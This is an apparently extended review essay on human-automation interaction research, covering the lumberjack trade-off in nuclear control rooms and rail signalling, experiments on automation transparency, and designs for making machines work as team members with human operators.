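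Their larger objection is to the choice of participants. Only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students, and their results for routine work differed. Airline pilots studied by Sarter and Schroeder did better with more automation. Military personnel studied by Calhoun and colleagues did worse, but they were working outside their own speciality. The other two studies, one of air traffic controllers and one of active-duty military personnel, found no significant trend.

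Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the lumberjack effect may describe simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but not complex work. They may be right, but three of these four studies can't establish this. Calhoun's study had six participants and the other military study had three in each condition, so either could easily have missed a real effect. The pilot study contributed only a score for routine performance.

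Expertise could change the result in either direction. Professionals know the process well and usually have colleagues who might notice what they miss. But they may also have had years to get used to automation that works, while a student in an experiment is likely to see a failure within the hour.

### Looking for operators who were out of the loop

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology had better data on professionals. Their paper *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* reanalyses four studies from the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme based in Norway. Three of the studies used Halden's own simulators, and the fourth used one belonging to the French electricity company EDF.

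The most recent of the four, from 2009, used automation that could take a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power. The automation handled the control tasks and basic monitoring, and the operators helped when something failed. The operators were unfamiliar with automation that ran a whole plant, and the researchers expected some of them to lose track of what it was doing.

To find these cases, the researchers searched the results for unusually poor situation awareness and task performance. A process expert pressed buttons to mark when a crew seemed to fall out of the loop and when it recovered. The researchers also had video, simulator logs and interviews. Experts then discarded the less convincing candidates, leaving 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators had stayed in the loop.

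Experts then analysed the 17 in more detail. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the expected loss of performance was absent.

That result is surprising, because the experiment seemed well suited to producing the problem. But it varied the staffing, displays and complexity of the scenarios while keeping automation high throughout, so we can't tell whether the same operators would have kept better track of a less automated plant. The filtering could also have removed real cases. An operator may lose track of a process for ten minutes without anyone noticing if nothing happens in that time that she needs to know about.

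### Trying to measure the automation in a scenario

The oldest of the four studies, from 1998, had the more basic difficulty of determining which of two situations is more automated, which a researcher must do to test the lumberjack effect.

The original researchers thought that the amount of automation and the nature of the work were too closely connected in a real plant to vary separately, so they compared different scenarios rather than switching automation on and off within one. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six scenarios and classified them by degree of automation and complexity. This kept the work realistic but made the results hard to interpret. If crews struggled in a highly automated scenario, the cause might have been the automation or something else about the scenario.

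Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the experts' classifications against what the equipment had done. In the simulated plant, automatic controllers held quantities such as temperature and pressure steady, protections stepped in before a value became unsafe, and programs switched groups of components on or off in sequence. For each scenario, they measured how many of these devices were involved, how long the devices were active, and how often and for how long operators did the job by hand instead.

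They then tried various formulas. One subtracted the number of manual actions from the number of automatic ones, another did the same with durations, and others combined the two or ignored the manual work. None reproduced the experts' classification, and they could justify almost any ranking of the six scenarios by changing the formula.

Different measures of automation can rank the same scenarios differently. In an invented example, one scenario has a single controller that runs for an hour, and another has twelve protections that each act for five seconds. The second is more automated if we count devices, but the first is far more automated if we count minutes. Neither count measures how much the operators needed to understand.

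Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the degree of automation may be an abstraction with no basis in reality, but this goes further than their evidence. They have shown that it is hard to compare whole scenarios in which different equipment does different jobs. It can still be easy to compare two versions of the same system when one does everything the other does and more.

Their finding does make the lumberjack effect less useful to designers, who often have to choose between mixtures of functions. Airlines have had similar trouble. According to the 2013 US report on flight path management, several defined levels of automation for their pilots as a simple hierarchy and later gave it up. Pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fall into a single order.

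### Two experiments with automated procedures

The other two Halden studies, both from 2002, avoided this problem by automating one job to different degrees. Nuclear operators do much of their work from written procedures, which tell them what to check and what to do next. A computerised procedure system shows these procedures on a screen and can carry out some of the steps.

The first experiment, in EDF's simulator, found the benefit predicted by the lumberjack effect but no significant harm. Participants did routine work more efficiently when the procedures were automated (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014). If automation made no difference, there would be a less than 1.4% chance of differences between conditions this large relative to the scatter in the results. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure.

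Judging by the numbers in brackets after F, the experiment had three conditions and, if everyone worked in all three, only six participants. With so few people, it could have missed quite a large effect on how they handled failures. Participants also worked alone instead of in crews, and they didn't have to use the procedure system. If they ignored it, its automation was unlikely to make them lose track of what was happening.

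The participants' occupation is also unclear. One of Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describes them as mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, but a later table in the same presentation lists them as licensed operators. Until someone resolves this, it is safer not to count the experiment as a test of licensed operators.

The second experiment was a better test. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) later made it their main evidence against the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The experiment used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the process behind it. Eight licensed crews of three worked through procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system. They did this manually in one condition and with increasing amounts of automated help from the procedure system in three others. During the work,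 a valve failed to close and the crew had to respond.

| Measure | Effect of more automation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant effect | |
| Task performance | No significant effect | |
| Workload | No significant effect | |
| Situation awareness | Better | F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 |
| Operators' ratings of their cooperation with the automation | Worse | F(3,63) = 14.69, p = 0.01 |
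| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | Worse | F(3,63) = 5.12, p < 0.01 |

The improvement in situation awareness is the most striking result because the lumberjack effect predicts a decline. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning report effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared, of 0.30 for situation awareness, 0.41 for the cooperation ratings and 0.20 for the out-of-the-loop ratings. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that a factor explains after removing variation due to the other factors in the experiment.

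Those three figures aren't directly comparable, though. The 0.30 comes from a separate test for a steady trend across the four conditions, as Jamieson and Skraaning mention in a footnote to their reply to Kaber. The other two match the overall F values, from which we can calculate the effect size as

3F / (3F + 63).

For situation awareness, this gives 8.04 / 71.04, or about 0.11. When all three results are measured on the same basis, the two larger ones support the lumberjack effect and the smallest contradicts it.

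### Was it a fair test?

Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that their results "fail to provide any support for the lumberjack model". Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections, some much stronger than others.

In the test, a valve in the plant stuck while the automated procedure system kept working. Wickens and colleagues argue that a proper test would have made the procedure system shut down or recommend a wrong step. They also point out that a more automated assistant might help a crew manage a fault in the plant, as long as the assistant keeps working.

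They are right that this differs from the failure their model describes. The result is still relevant to control rooms, because an operator who has stopped following the process closely might also be slow to notice a stuck valve. The experiment found no sign of that. The two kinds of failure can also be hard to tell apart. When MCAS received a false reading, it did what Boeing had programmed it to do, and researchers were still arguing in 2024 about what counts as an automation failure.

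**The experiment's measure of awareness was flawed.** After each scenario, operators judged which of several plant measurements had been important. Wickens and colleagues say that this partly tests general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed.

Jamieson and Skraaning had expected complaints about this questionnaire. They noted that it had worked well in another Halden experiment, where its scores had reflected differences between scenarios. General knowledge also can't easily explain why scores rose with automation, because the same crews worked in every condition. But the main objection is still that the questionnaire didn't ask about the current state of the plant, which operators need to know to handle a failure. Operators also answered it afterwards, so they could have worked out what mattered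 only when it was too late to help. The experiment therefore doesn't show that automation improved situation awareness in the sense that the lumberjack effect requires.

The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, which Wickens and colleagues would predict. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews' measured performance hadn't declined.

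The ratings show that "any support" was an overstatement, but they don't show that crews handled the failure worse, which is the prediction that matters most for safety. The operators may have noticed a real problem that the scenarios were too easy to expose, or they may have disliked the more automated versions for reasons that didn't affect the outcome. A clearer display might have helped, although Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found no such benefit when automation took over procedural actions.

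**Eight crews are too few.** A small experiment can miss an effect, so finding none is weak evidence that none exists. Wickens and colleagues complained that Jamieson and Skraaning hadn't reported their experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

Suppose a highly automated procedure slows the response to a fault by an average of 30 seconds, and the slowdown varies between crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. With eight crews, a standard test comparing two conditions would fail to detect the slowdown about three times in four. If the average slowdown were 60 seconds, the test would still miss it about one time in three, and either delay could matter in a nuclear plant.

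This is therefore a good objection to the results on response time and task performance. It is a weaker objection to the awareness result, which was statistically significant despite the small sample.

**The experiment measured how people handled failures, but not routine performance.** The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between the two, so the experiment couldn't test the whole model, as Wickens and colleagues say. But the prediction about failures can be wrong even if the one about routine work is right, and few people doubt that automation can help with routine work. A well-designed study of failures alone would therefore still tell us something important.

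In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections and stood by their conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory was trivially small. They may be right about its size, but eight crews are too few to distinguish a trivial effect from a moderate one.

Their more modest claim still holds after the exchange. Designers of nuclear control rooms have little direct evidence that automating a procedure will make crews worse at handling faults, and they shouldn't treat results from students as such evidence. Wickens and colleagues agree that the question remains open for complex work and needs more research of this kind.

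### Railway signallers

*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, also tested experts, in this case rail signallers. Signallers authorise trains to move through a network, decide which goes first at junctions, and reroute them when something goes wrong. The study compared three ways of working, all widely used on British railways.

In the manual condition, the signaller set every train's route. With "auto-routes", the equipment sent trains along a path the signaller had set up in advance, and the signaller handled any train that needed a different one. The most automated version, Automatic Route Setting, used the timetable to choose routes and resolve conflicts between trains. The three conditions are clearly ordered from least to most automated, so the experiment avoided the trouble Jamieson and Skraaning had with their scenarios.

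Six signallers from a large London signal box took part, each with at least five years' experience there. They used a training simulator that worked like their normal workstation. Each signaller spent half an hour in each condition. After 15 minutes, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to route trains around it. Route Setting couldn't be relied on to decide correctly during the disruption, because its algorithms didn't allow for every circumstance.

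Every two minutes, the signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9. The simulator also scored them on how well the trains kept to the timetable.

| | Manual | Auto-routes | Automatic Route Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Timetable score for the whole session | 75% | 82% | 85% |

The results fit the first half of the lumberjack effect well. Signallers had less work with more automation, and timetable scores were higher with both automated versions than with manual control. Scores also varied least between signallers when they used Route Setting.

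Workload rose more after the closure with Route Setting (1.92 points) than with the other methods (a little over one point). Signallers using Route Setting had often sat back from the screens before the closure, which they almost never did when working manually, and then had to switch quickly from watching to intervening. Balfe and colleagues compare this to "clumsy automation", which helps most when there is little to do and becomes a burden when things get busy. Workload after the closure was still lowest with Route Setting, partly because it continued to handle trains elsewhere on the network.

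Some of the extra work came from controlling the automation itself. Signallers can place an electronic reminder on a signal to stop anyone from setting a route through it. Reminders are mainly for safety, but signallers also use them to stop Route Setting from sending a train the wrong way. In the experiment, they spent nearly five times as long placing reminders with Route Setting as with auto-routes. This is a problem of directability, because the signallers got the automation to do what they wanted by blocking its other options.

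The experiment gives much less evidence about how people cope with failures. The simulator produced one score for the full half-hour, so Balfe and colleagues couldn't separate performance during the disruption from performance before it. They didn't measure situation awareness because they had no validated way to measure it in signallers. The researcher also told the signallers about the closure, so they didn't have to notice that something had gone wrong, which is the hardest part of many automation failures.

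The signallers' average timetable score with auto-routes, the middle option, was only three percentage points lower than with Route Setting, and two of the six did better with auto-routes. Balfe and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of automation might provide much of the benefit at a lower cost. The difference in average scores wasn't statistically significant, but an experiment with six signallers could easily have missed a real advantage for the more automated system.

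## Does it help to show operators what the automation is doing?

A machine's display can reveal a lot or very little about what it is doing, however much of the task it does. Automation transparency is the principle that a display should show the machine's goals, activity and limits, so that operators don't have to guess them. This would presumably help pilots who ask "What is it doing now?" But extra information takes time to read, and operators may accept a machine's reasoning without checking it if it is laid out neatly on a screen.

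### Seeing into the machine and seeing through it

Engineers use "transparent" in two almost opposite senses, according to *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a review for Idaho National Laboratory. In human factors research, a transparent machine is one whose workings the operator can see. In fields such as remote operation, the word describes a machine that the operator hardly notices while working on the task.

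Operators are sometimes better off not noticing the automation. Electronic stability control silently corrects for lost grip while a driver is braking or steering. It saves thousands of lives a year, and a driver in a skid would gain little from seeing its calculations. Boeing hid MCAS from pilots in much the same way, but they did have to step in. Hiding automation therefore makes sense when operators will hardly ever need to understand it or take over from it, but designers can misjudge when that is true.

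Skraaning and colleagues expect that a display showing all the workings of advanced automation would almost certainly overload its operators, so designers have to choose what to show.

### A display with three levels

The best-known guide to that choice is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and her colleagues developed for military systems. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) write in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that the model is meant to help people understand a machine partner's judgement and trust it to the right degree. A display can show what the machine is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen.

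A simplified version of a display from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment at the University of Western Australia, shows how this works. An operator has to send one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area, and software recommends one. Suppose that arriving quickly matters most. Vehicle 1 would normally take 12 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 14, but rain on vehicle 1's route will add 5 minutes. (These numbers are invented.)

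| Level | The operator's question | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | What is it trying to do? | A recommendation of vehicle 2, and a table with travel time in the largest row because it counts most |
| 2. Reasoning | Why? | A rain symbol and "+5" above vehicle 1's bar on a graph |
| 3. Projected outcome | What will happen? | Bars showing arrival in 17 minutes for vehicle 1 and 14 for vehicle 2 |

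The second and third levels should make mistakes easier to catch. If the software leaves the rain out of its calculation, it recommends vehicle 1 and shows a 12-minute bar with no rain symbol above it. An operator who compares the graph with the map can spot the missing symbol. With only the first level, she would have to redo the calculation to find the mistake.

In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues examined the published tests of the model and concluded that nobody had yet validated it, partly because designers had interpreted the levels differently. The same kind of information could appear at different levels in different displays, even those from the laboratory that had proposed the model. Later work has the same problem. The 2024 Western Australian experiment treated an explanation of how the software made its calculations as level 2, but Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering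 Automation Transparency*, treated a very similar explanation as level 3. Experiments with conflicting results for "level 3" may therefore have tested different things.

The reviewers also wanted comparisons with a baseline display that lacked the extra information. An experiment that only compares three levels of information with two can't show whether either is better than none.

The results were patchy. Performance and trust sometimes improved as predicted, but workload mostly didn't change. Evidence on situation awareness, which the model is named after, was especially thin. Three of the publications reported no results for it, one found no effect, and one found effects the reviewers called small. The review lists these effect sizes as 0.6 to 0.7, which would be enormous, so the reviewers presumably meant 0.06 to 0.07. That is a medium effect by the usual convention, so they may have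 slightly understated it. Their main conclusion is still fair, because one modest result isn't much support for a general design model.

### Professionals with realistic equipment

Transparency looks more promising in some experiments with trained operators. Skraaning and Jamieson tested it in three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in full-scope simulators. In the first two, they made visible the many small automatic devices that run parts of the plant, including controllers, protections and interlocks (which block an action until conditions are safe). This appeared to improve the crews' performance.

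In the third experiment, the automation carried out procedures, and separate displays presented it as an agent, meaning software that works through a task step by step. The benefit did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore recommended transparency for component automation but advised caution about extending it to agents.

The difference may be due to how much operators have to follow. A controller that keeps a tank at a set level does one thing, and a small symbol beside the tank can show whether it is working. An agent working through a procedure may affect many parts of the plant, and following its progress could take up much of an operator's attention. Skraaning and colleagues mention a 2009 experiment in Halden's simulator in which this kind of transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main work. But the third nuclear experiment changed both the automation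 and the displays, so we can't tell from it whether agents are inherently harder to make transparent or whether those displays were poor.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret the output of an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four levels of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. More information improved their situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but displays with more information cancelled out that effect.

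The preparation may have helped. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they needed to know, then developed the displays with five navigators over several rounds. Few designers of experimental displays seem to prepare this thoroughly.

The navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning. The delay may not matter when a ship has ten minutes to turn, but it could matter a great deal when only one minute is left, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn against assuming that the same displays will suit urgent tasks. Their experiment also tested whether navigators understood the system, not whether they could recover from its mistakes. People who are shown a system's reasoning should be better at answering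 questions about it, but they still have to use what they know to catch a mistake.

### Right advice and wrong advice

The 2024 Western Australian experiment measured whether people caught mistakes. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions with the vehicle software. Half the missions used the full display, and half used a reduced one that showed only the recommendation and how much each consideration counted. The software recommended the wrong vehicle on a quarter of the missions, and the students knew it was only "reasonably reliable".

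With the full display, students accepted correct advice more often, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They also decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the software more.

The paper's title refers to better "accuracy", and it reports that students became better at telling good advice from bad. This is correct in a technical sense, but it is easy to misread. The usual measure, d′, compares how often people accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice:

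d′ = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose students accept 80% of the right advice and 35% of the wrong advice. Their d′ is 0.84 − (−0.39), or about 1.23. A new display raises their acceptance of right advice to 88%, but they still accept 35% of the wrong advice. Their d′ rises by about a quarter, to 1.18 − (−0.39), or about 1.56, even though they catch no more mistakes than before.

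Accepting more good advice is still a benefit. For a pilot, ignoring a correct instruction to climb away from another aircraft can be as bad as following a wrong one. But adding the software's reasoning to a display may not help operators notice its errors.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that two earlier studies by members of the group, using similar tasks, also found that transparency made people more inclined to agree with the software. In a similar 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

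An earlier experiment from Western Australia had a more encouraging result. The researchers told participants before each set of missions how reliable the software would be. The fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when the software was less reliable, but made no difference when it was more reliable. People may check a machine's reasoning only if they expect to find something wrong with it. That could explain why the other experiments were less encouraging, and it would make transparency least useful for catching rare failures.

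### Does the recommendation discourage checking?

If operators stop checking because the software has already given them an answer, designers could keep the analysis and remove the recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues tried this with 142 students. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The recommendations were correct 82.5% of the time. Some students saw only the basic map and figures, while others also saw graphs of the software's calculations.

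Overall, students chose the right vehicle more often with recommendations (89% of missions) than without (85%). The graphs improved accuracy when students also had a recommendation, but made no clear difference when they didn't. This doesn't establish that graphs help only alongside recommendations, because the graphs' benefit did not differ significantly between the two situations (p = 0.28).

After each mission, Gegoff and colleagues also asked the students with graphs whether the software's information had been accurate. They answered correctly 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The recommendation seemed to make students check a little less carefully, but the one-point difference is very small.

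The high scores are more interesting than the difference. The information was accurate on only about two-thirds of missions, so students who always answered "accurate" would have scored far lower. The students knew they would be asked about errors every time, and they received feedback on their answers. No group saw the graphs without being asked the question, so we can't say how much the question helped. The experiment does show that students can find errors in a display like this when looking for them is part of their task.

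The graphs also help to explain why experiments disagree about speed. Students took longer to reach correct decisions with graphs (17.8 seconds) than without them (14.2 seconds), but they were faster with detailed graphs (15.7 seconds) than with simpler ones (19.9 seconds). The simpler graphs showed only the software's final scores, so a student who wanted to check a score had to work out where it came from. The detailed graphs showed the relevant symbols and numbers above each bar. Transparency can therefore appear to slow people down or speed them up, depending on what a study compares it with.

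### Confidence ratings and explanations

Software can also display an estimate of how likely its advice is to be right. In the 2024 experiment, about half the students saw a label saying that the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. They used the labels, rejecting more of both the wrong and the right advice when confidence was lower. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the labels brought no overall benefit.

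A 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter had better results. Pilots who were shown how confident an automatic aid was in its advice about ice on the aircraft were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting it. Advice that is right 60% of the time is much harder to use, because a pilot who rejects all of it discards more good advice than bad, and can't tell from the confidence label which four recommendations in ten are wrong.

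Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence ratings. They asked 56 students to steer a simulated ship away from another vessel, with advice from software called Caskade. Students who saw a rating followed Caskade's advice to turn 75% of the time, not significantly more than the 72% for students who didn't see one.

The ratings may have varied too little to help. On the easiest problems, Caskade was always right but displayed 75–80% confidence. On the hardest, it was wrong 41% of the time but still displayed 65–69%. A student who trusted these numbers would have thought the easy and hard recommendations were almost equally reliable. Students seem to have learned more from the feedback after each problem, since they followed the advice less often on hard problems whether or not they saw a rating.

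An explanation before the task looked more useful. Ships normally avoid a collision by turning right and passing behind the other vessel, but turning left is occasionally safer. In an earlier study, students followed only 48% of Caskade's correct recommendations to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues changed the software to take the turn-right rule into account, and told 72 new students that it did. These students followed 61% of the correct recommendations to turn left. They also followed 68% of the wrong advice, compared with 85% in the earlier group.

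This is one of the few results in which people did better both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. But the comparison is between two separate studies, and the software changed along with the explanation. Each student also saw only four wrong recommendations. Pharmer and colleagues first report that ships passed at safer distances than in the earlier study, but later say the distances were equivalent. The idea is still worth testing properly, because an explanation given in advance doesn't compete for attention during the task.

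### When the automation takes over part of the job

Most of these experiments involved one decision at a time. Pilots usually have several jobs, and a new panel gives them something else to watch. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues studied this problem for the US Army with 24 military pilots. In a simple desktop simulation, the pilots responded to warning lights, tuned radios, tracked a moving target and managed fuel. When a computer model estimated that a pilot had too much to do, the automation could take over one of these jobs, then hand it back when the pilot was less busy.

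Each pilot flew four ten-minute sessions. In two, the system suggested handoffs and the pilot decided whether to make them. In the other two, the system made them automatically. In one session of each type, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the handoff thresholds, and gave the pilot some control over the settings.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload, and that the best arrangement was voluntary handoffs without it. They advise designers to leave such information off by default and provide it selectively or on request. Their average results don't fit this advice very well:

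| | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, panel | Voluntary, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The pilots' ratings of their own workload hardly changed. Multitasking and prediction both look better with the panel, although the report's summary describes them as worse. The conclusion about workload comes from a statistical combination of ten measures, and these averages don't clearly show why the panel should count as a burden. However, the panel was associated with poorer understanding when handoffs were forced.

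The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger. Pilots understood the situation better when they made the handoff decision themselves, with or without the panel. The test may explain part of this, since one of the questions was which jobs the automation had recently been doing. A pilot who has just pressed the switch has an advantage on that question, but would have the same advantage in a real cockpit.

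Letting people choose how much information to see hasn't had a similar benefit. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that it made people no more accurate than giving them a fixed amount.

### Better decisions and better recoveries

The broadest analysis of transparency, a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, covered both normal operation and responses to automation failures. Pharmer and colleagues report that it found benefits for accuracy, speed and situation awareness. They call the effect on accuracy large in one place and small to medium in another, so its size is unclear from their account. The meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend more on automation, which is useful unless the automation is wrong, when it becomes risky.

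An average score can hide that risk. If software is right on a proportion r of occasions, a person who can only accept or reject its advice will be correct on

r × (right advice accepted) + (1 − r) × (wrong advice rejected).

Suppose the software is right 99% of the time. With a new display, operators accept 88% of its right advice instead of 80%, but they also accept 55% of its wrong advice instead of 35%. Their overall accuracy still rises from about 80% to 88%, because wrong advice is so rare. Whether the display does more good than harm depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

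Rejecting bad advice is also only a small part of recovering from a failure. In the vehicle experiments, the software's mistake had no further effect once the student chose the other vehicle. The student also had to make a decision on every mission, and found out afterwards whether it was right. A pilot isn't prompted to judge whether her automation is correct, and the aircraft keeps moving while she works out what is wrong and how to take over.

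## Can a machine be designed to work as a team member?

A display can show a captain what a machine is doing, but a good first officer also notices when the captain is overloaded, asks which of two goals matters more, and changes what he is doing when told to. In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues used the theory of joint activity to describe ten challenges in designing machines that work with people in this way.

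### The ten challenges

The first challenge on the list is agreeing to work together. A machine would have to adopt the team's goal and warn its partners before it dropped out. It would also have to negotiate when goals changed or clashed (challenge 7) and treat its plans as drafts that its partners could alter (challenge 8).

Conventional automation does only part of this. Some systems give adequate warning before they hand over control. International rules for automated lane keeping, for instance, normally require a car to prompt the driver to take over, then wait at least ten seconds before it begins slowing to a halt. Negotiation is much rarer. A flight computer can report that it won't meet the next altitude limit, but the pilots have to work out what to give up.

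A team member also needs some idea of how the others are doing. The machine would have to recognise when its partner was in trouble (challenge 2) and pick up signals such as a long pause or a sudden rush of commands (challenge 6). Some cars have a camera that detects when the driver is drowsy or looking away. This helps, but a driver can look straight ahead without realising that the car has stopped steering. The US Army experiment with adaptive automation went further by estimating each pilot's workload, though only in a desktop simulation.

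Machines do better at being predictable (challenge 3), taking direction (challenge 4) and showing their status and intentions (challenge 5). To make machines easier to direct, Klein and his colleagues favoured policies, which are explicit limits that people can change while the machine is running. For example, a policy might set a boundary that a drone may not cross.

Predictability is harder to achieve when the machine adapts to its user. Suppose a car starts braking later to match its driver's habit, while the driver is learning to leave the braking to the car. The driver then expects the car to brake earlier than it now does, and the car is matching a habit the driver has just given up.

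The last two challenges are for team members to direct each other's attention sensibly (challenge 9) and to limit the effort that coordinating takes (challenge 10). During an army exercise that the researchers watched, a brigade commander phoned a member of his staff to check that he had seen a change on a shared display, because the equipment couldn't show whether he had.

Designers usually use alarms to direct people's attention, but it is hard to choose when an alarm should sound. For example, an autopilot might be holding the wings level while ice builds up on one of them. An alarm that sounds when the autopilot has used 30% of its available correction will go off on many harmless flights, but one that sounds at 95% may leave the crew only seconds to prepare. Airliners do hold back less urgent alerts during take-off, under a fixed but sensible rule.

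The challenges also conflict with each other. A machine that reports more of its intentions takes up more of its partner's time, and one that adapts better may be harder to predict. "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" doesn't specify how much of each quality is enough, so its list works better as a set of questions than as a specification. The paper doesn't predict complete success. It suggests that machines might eventually join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking instructions too literally and missing hints.

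### Seeing and redirecting

Designers may find a shorter list more useful. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning. People should be able to see what the machine is doing in relation to the process it controls, and to redirect it fluently.

Directing a machine "fluently" requires more than an off switch. The Ethiopian 737 MAX pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser motor, but they needed that motor themselves. A more directable system would have let them stop the automatic movements while still using the motor.

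Both qualities matter more as the machine gains authority. If a machine acts only on command, its operator knows roughly what it is doing because she has just told it what to do. Once it can start and stop things by itself, she needs another way to find out. And if it can move the controls further or faster, she has less time to correct a mistake. So if a machine is given more authority and neither quality improves, its operator is less able to supervise it, even if it makes no more mistakes than before.

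Christoffersen and Woods also argued that many of these systems work adequately only because people compensate for machines that coordinate poorly with them, much as airlines rely on pilots to catch problems.

### Coactive design

An engineer still has to turn these qualities into software. Coactive design is a method for doing that, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe most fully in *Coactive Design* (2014). They complain that research on teamwork tends to produce lists of good characteristics, which are hard to translate into control algorithms and screens.

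Their method starts with what each partner lacks. A blind person needs help finding the way, which a guide dog can provide. But the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go, which wasn't necessary before. Designers who simply divide a task between a person and a machine tend to overlook these new needs.

Some help between teammates is essential, such as opening a door for a robot that can't open it, and some is optional, such as mentioning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle the optional help.

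Help also requires some ability in both the giver and the receiver. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues pointed out that a person can help a robot navigate only if its navigation software accepts outside guidance. If a designer builds the robot to work alone and adds the operator's screen later, the software may be unable to use the operator's advice.

To find out what help to support, the designer fills in a table called an interdependence analysis:

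1. Break the task into steps, and list the knowledge, senses and skills that each step requires.
2. For each partner, judge whether they could do the step reliably, unreliably, only in part, or not at all.
3. Judge whether anyone else could help, and whether their help would be essential, make the step more reliable, or just make it more efficient.
4. Choose which of these arrangements to support, then work out what each partner would need to see, predict and direct.

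Johnson and several co-authors used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team controlled a simulated humanoid robot in a simulated disaster area. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. This is a simplified analysis of picking up the hose:

| Step | Who can do it | Who can assist | What they must see, predict or direct |
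|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | The operator | The robot, by sending video | The operator must see the video and be able to give the robot the hose's position |
| Take steps without falling | The robot | Nobody, because signals take at least half a second | The operator must be able to rely on the robot's balance |
| Position the hand | Either, but neither is fully reliable | Each can assist the other | The operator must see which arm positions are possible, predict where the arm will go, and be able to correct it |
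| Check the grip | The operator | The robot, by supplying data for a three-dimensional view | The operator must see past the hand, and be able to stop the robot and try again |

The team used the analysis to decide where to spend its time. Nobody could help the robot balance, so the engineers put a lot of work into its walking software. They didn't write software to recognise the hose, because the operator could easily recognise it. The operator dragged a virtual hose over the real one on the screen, which gave the robot the hose's position.

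The table also explained one of the team's failures. The engineers had recorded a successful grasp as a script, a fixed sequence of movements for the robot to replay. The script kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it either. The engineers then let the operator step through the script and see each movement in advance, but any failure still meant abandoning the script and writing another. The script finally worked when the operator could also change, repeat or skip a movement, which showed that the team had needed to add both observability and directability.

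### Did the method help?

Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified for the competition. Johnson's team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), won with 52 out of 60 points, and the second and third teams scored 39 and 34. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, so the win wasn't due to fewer falls.

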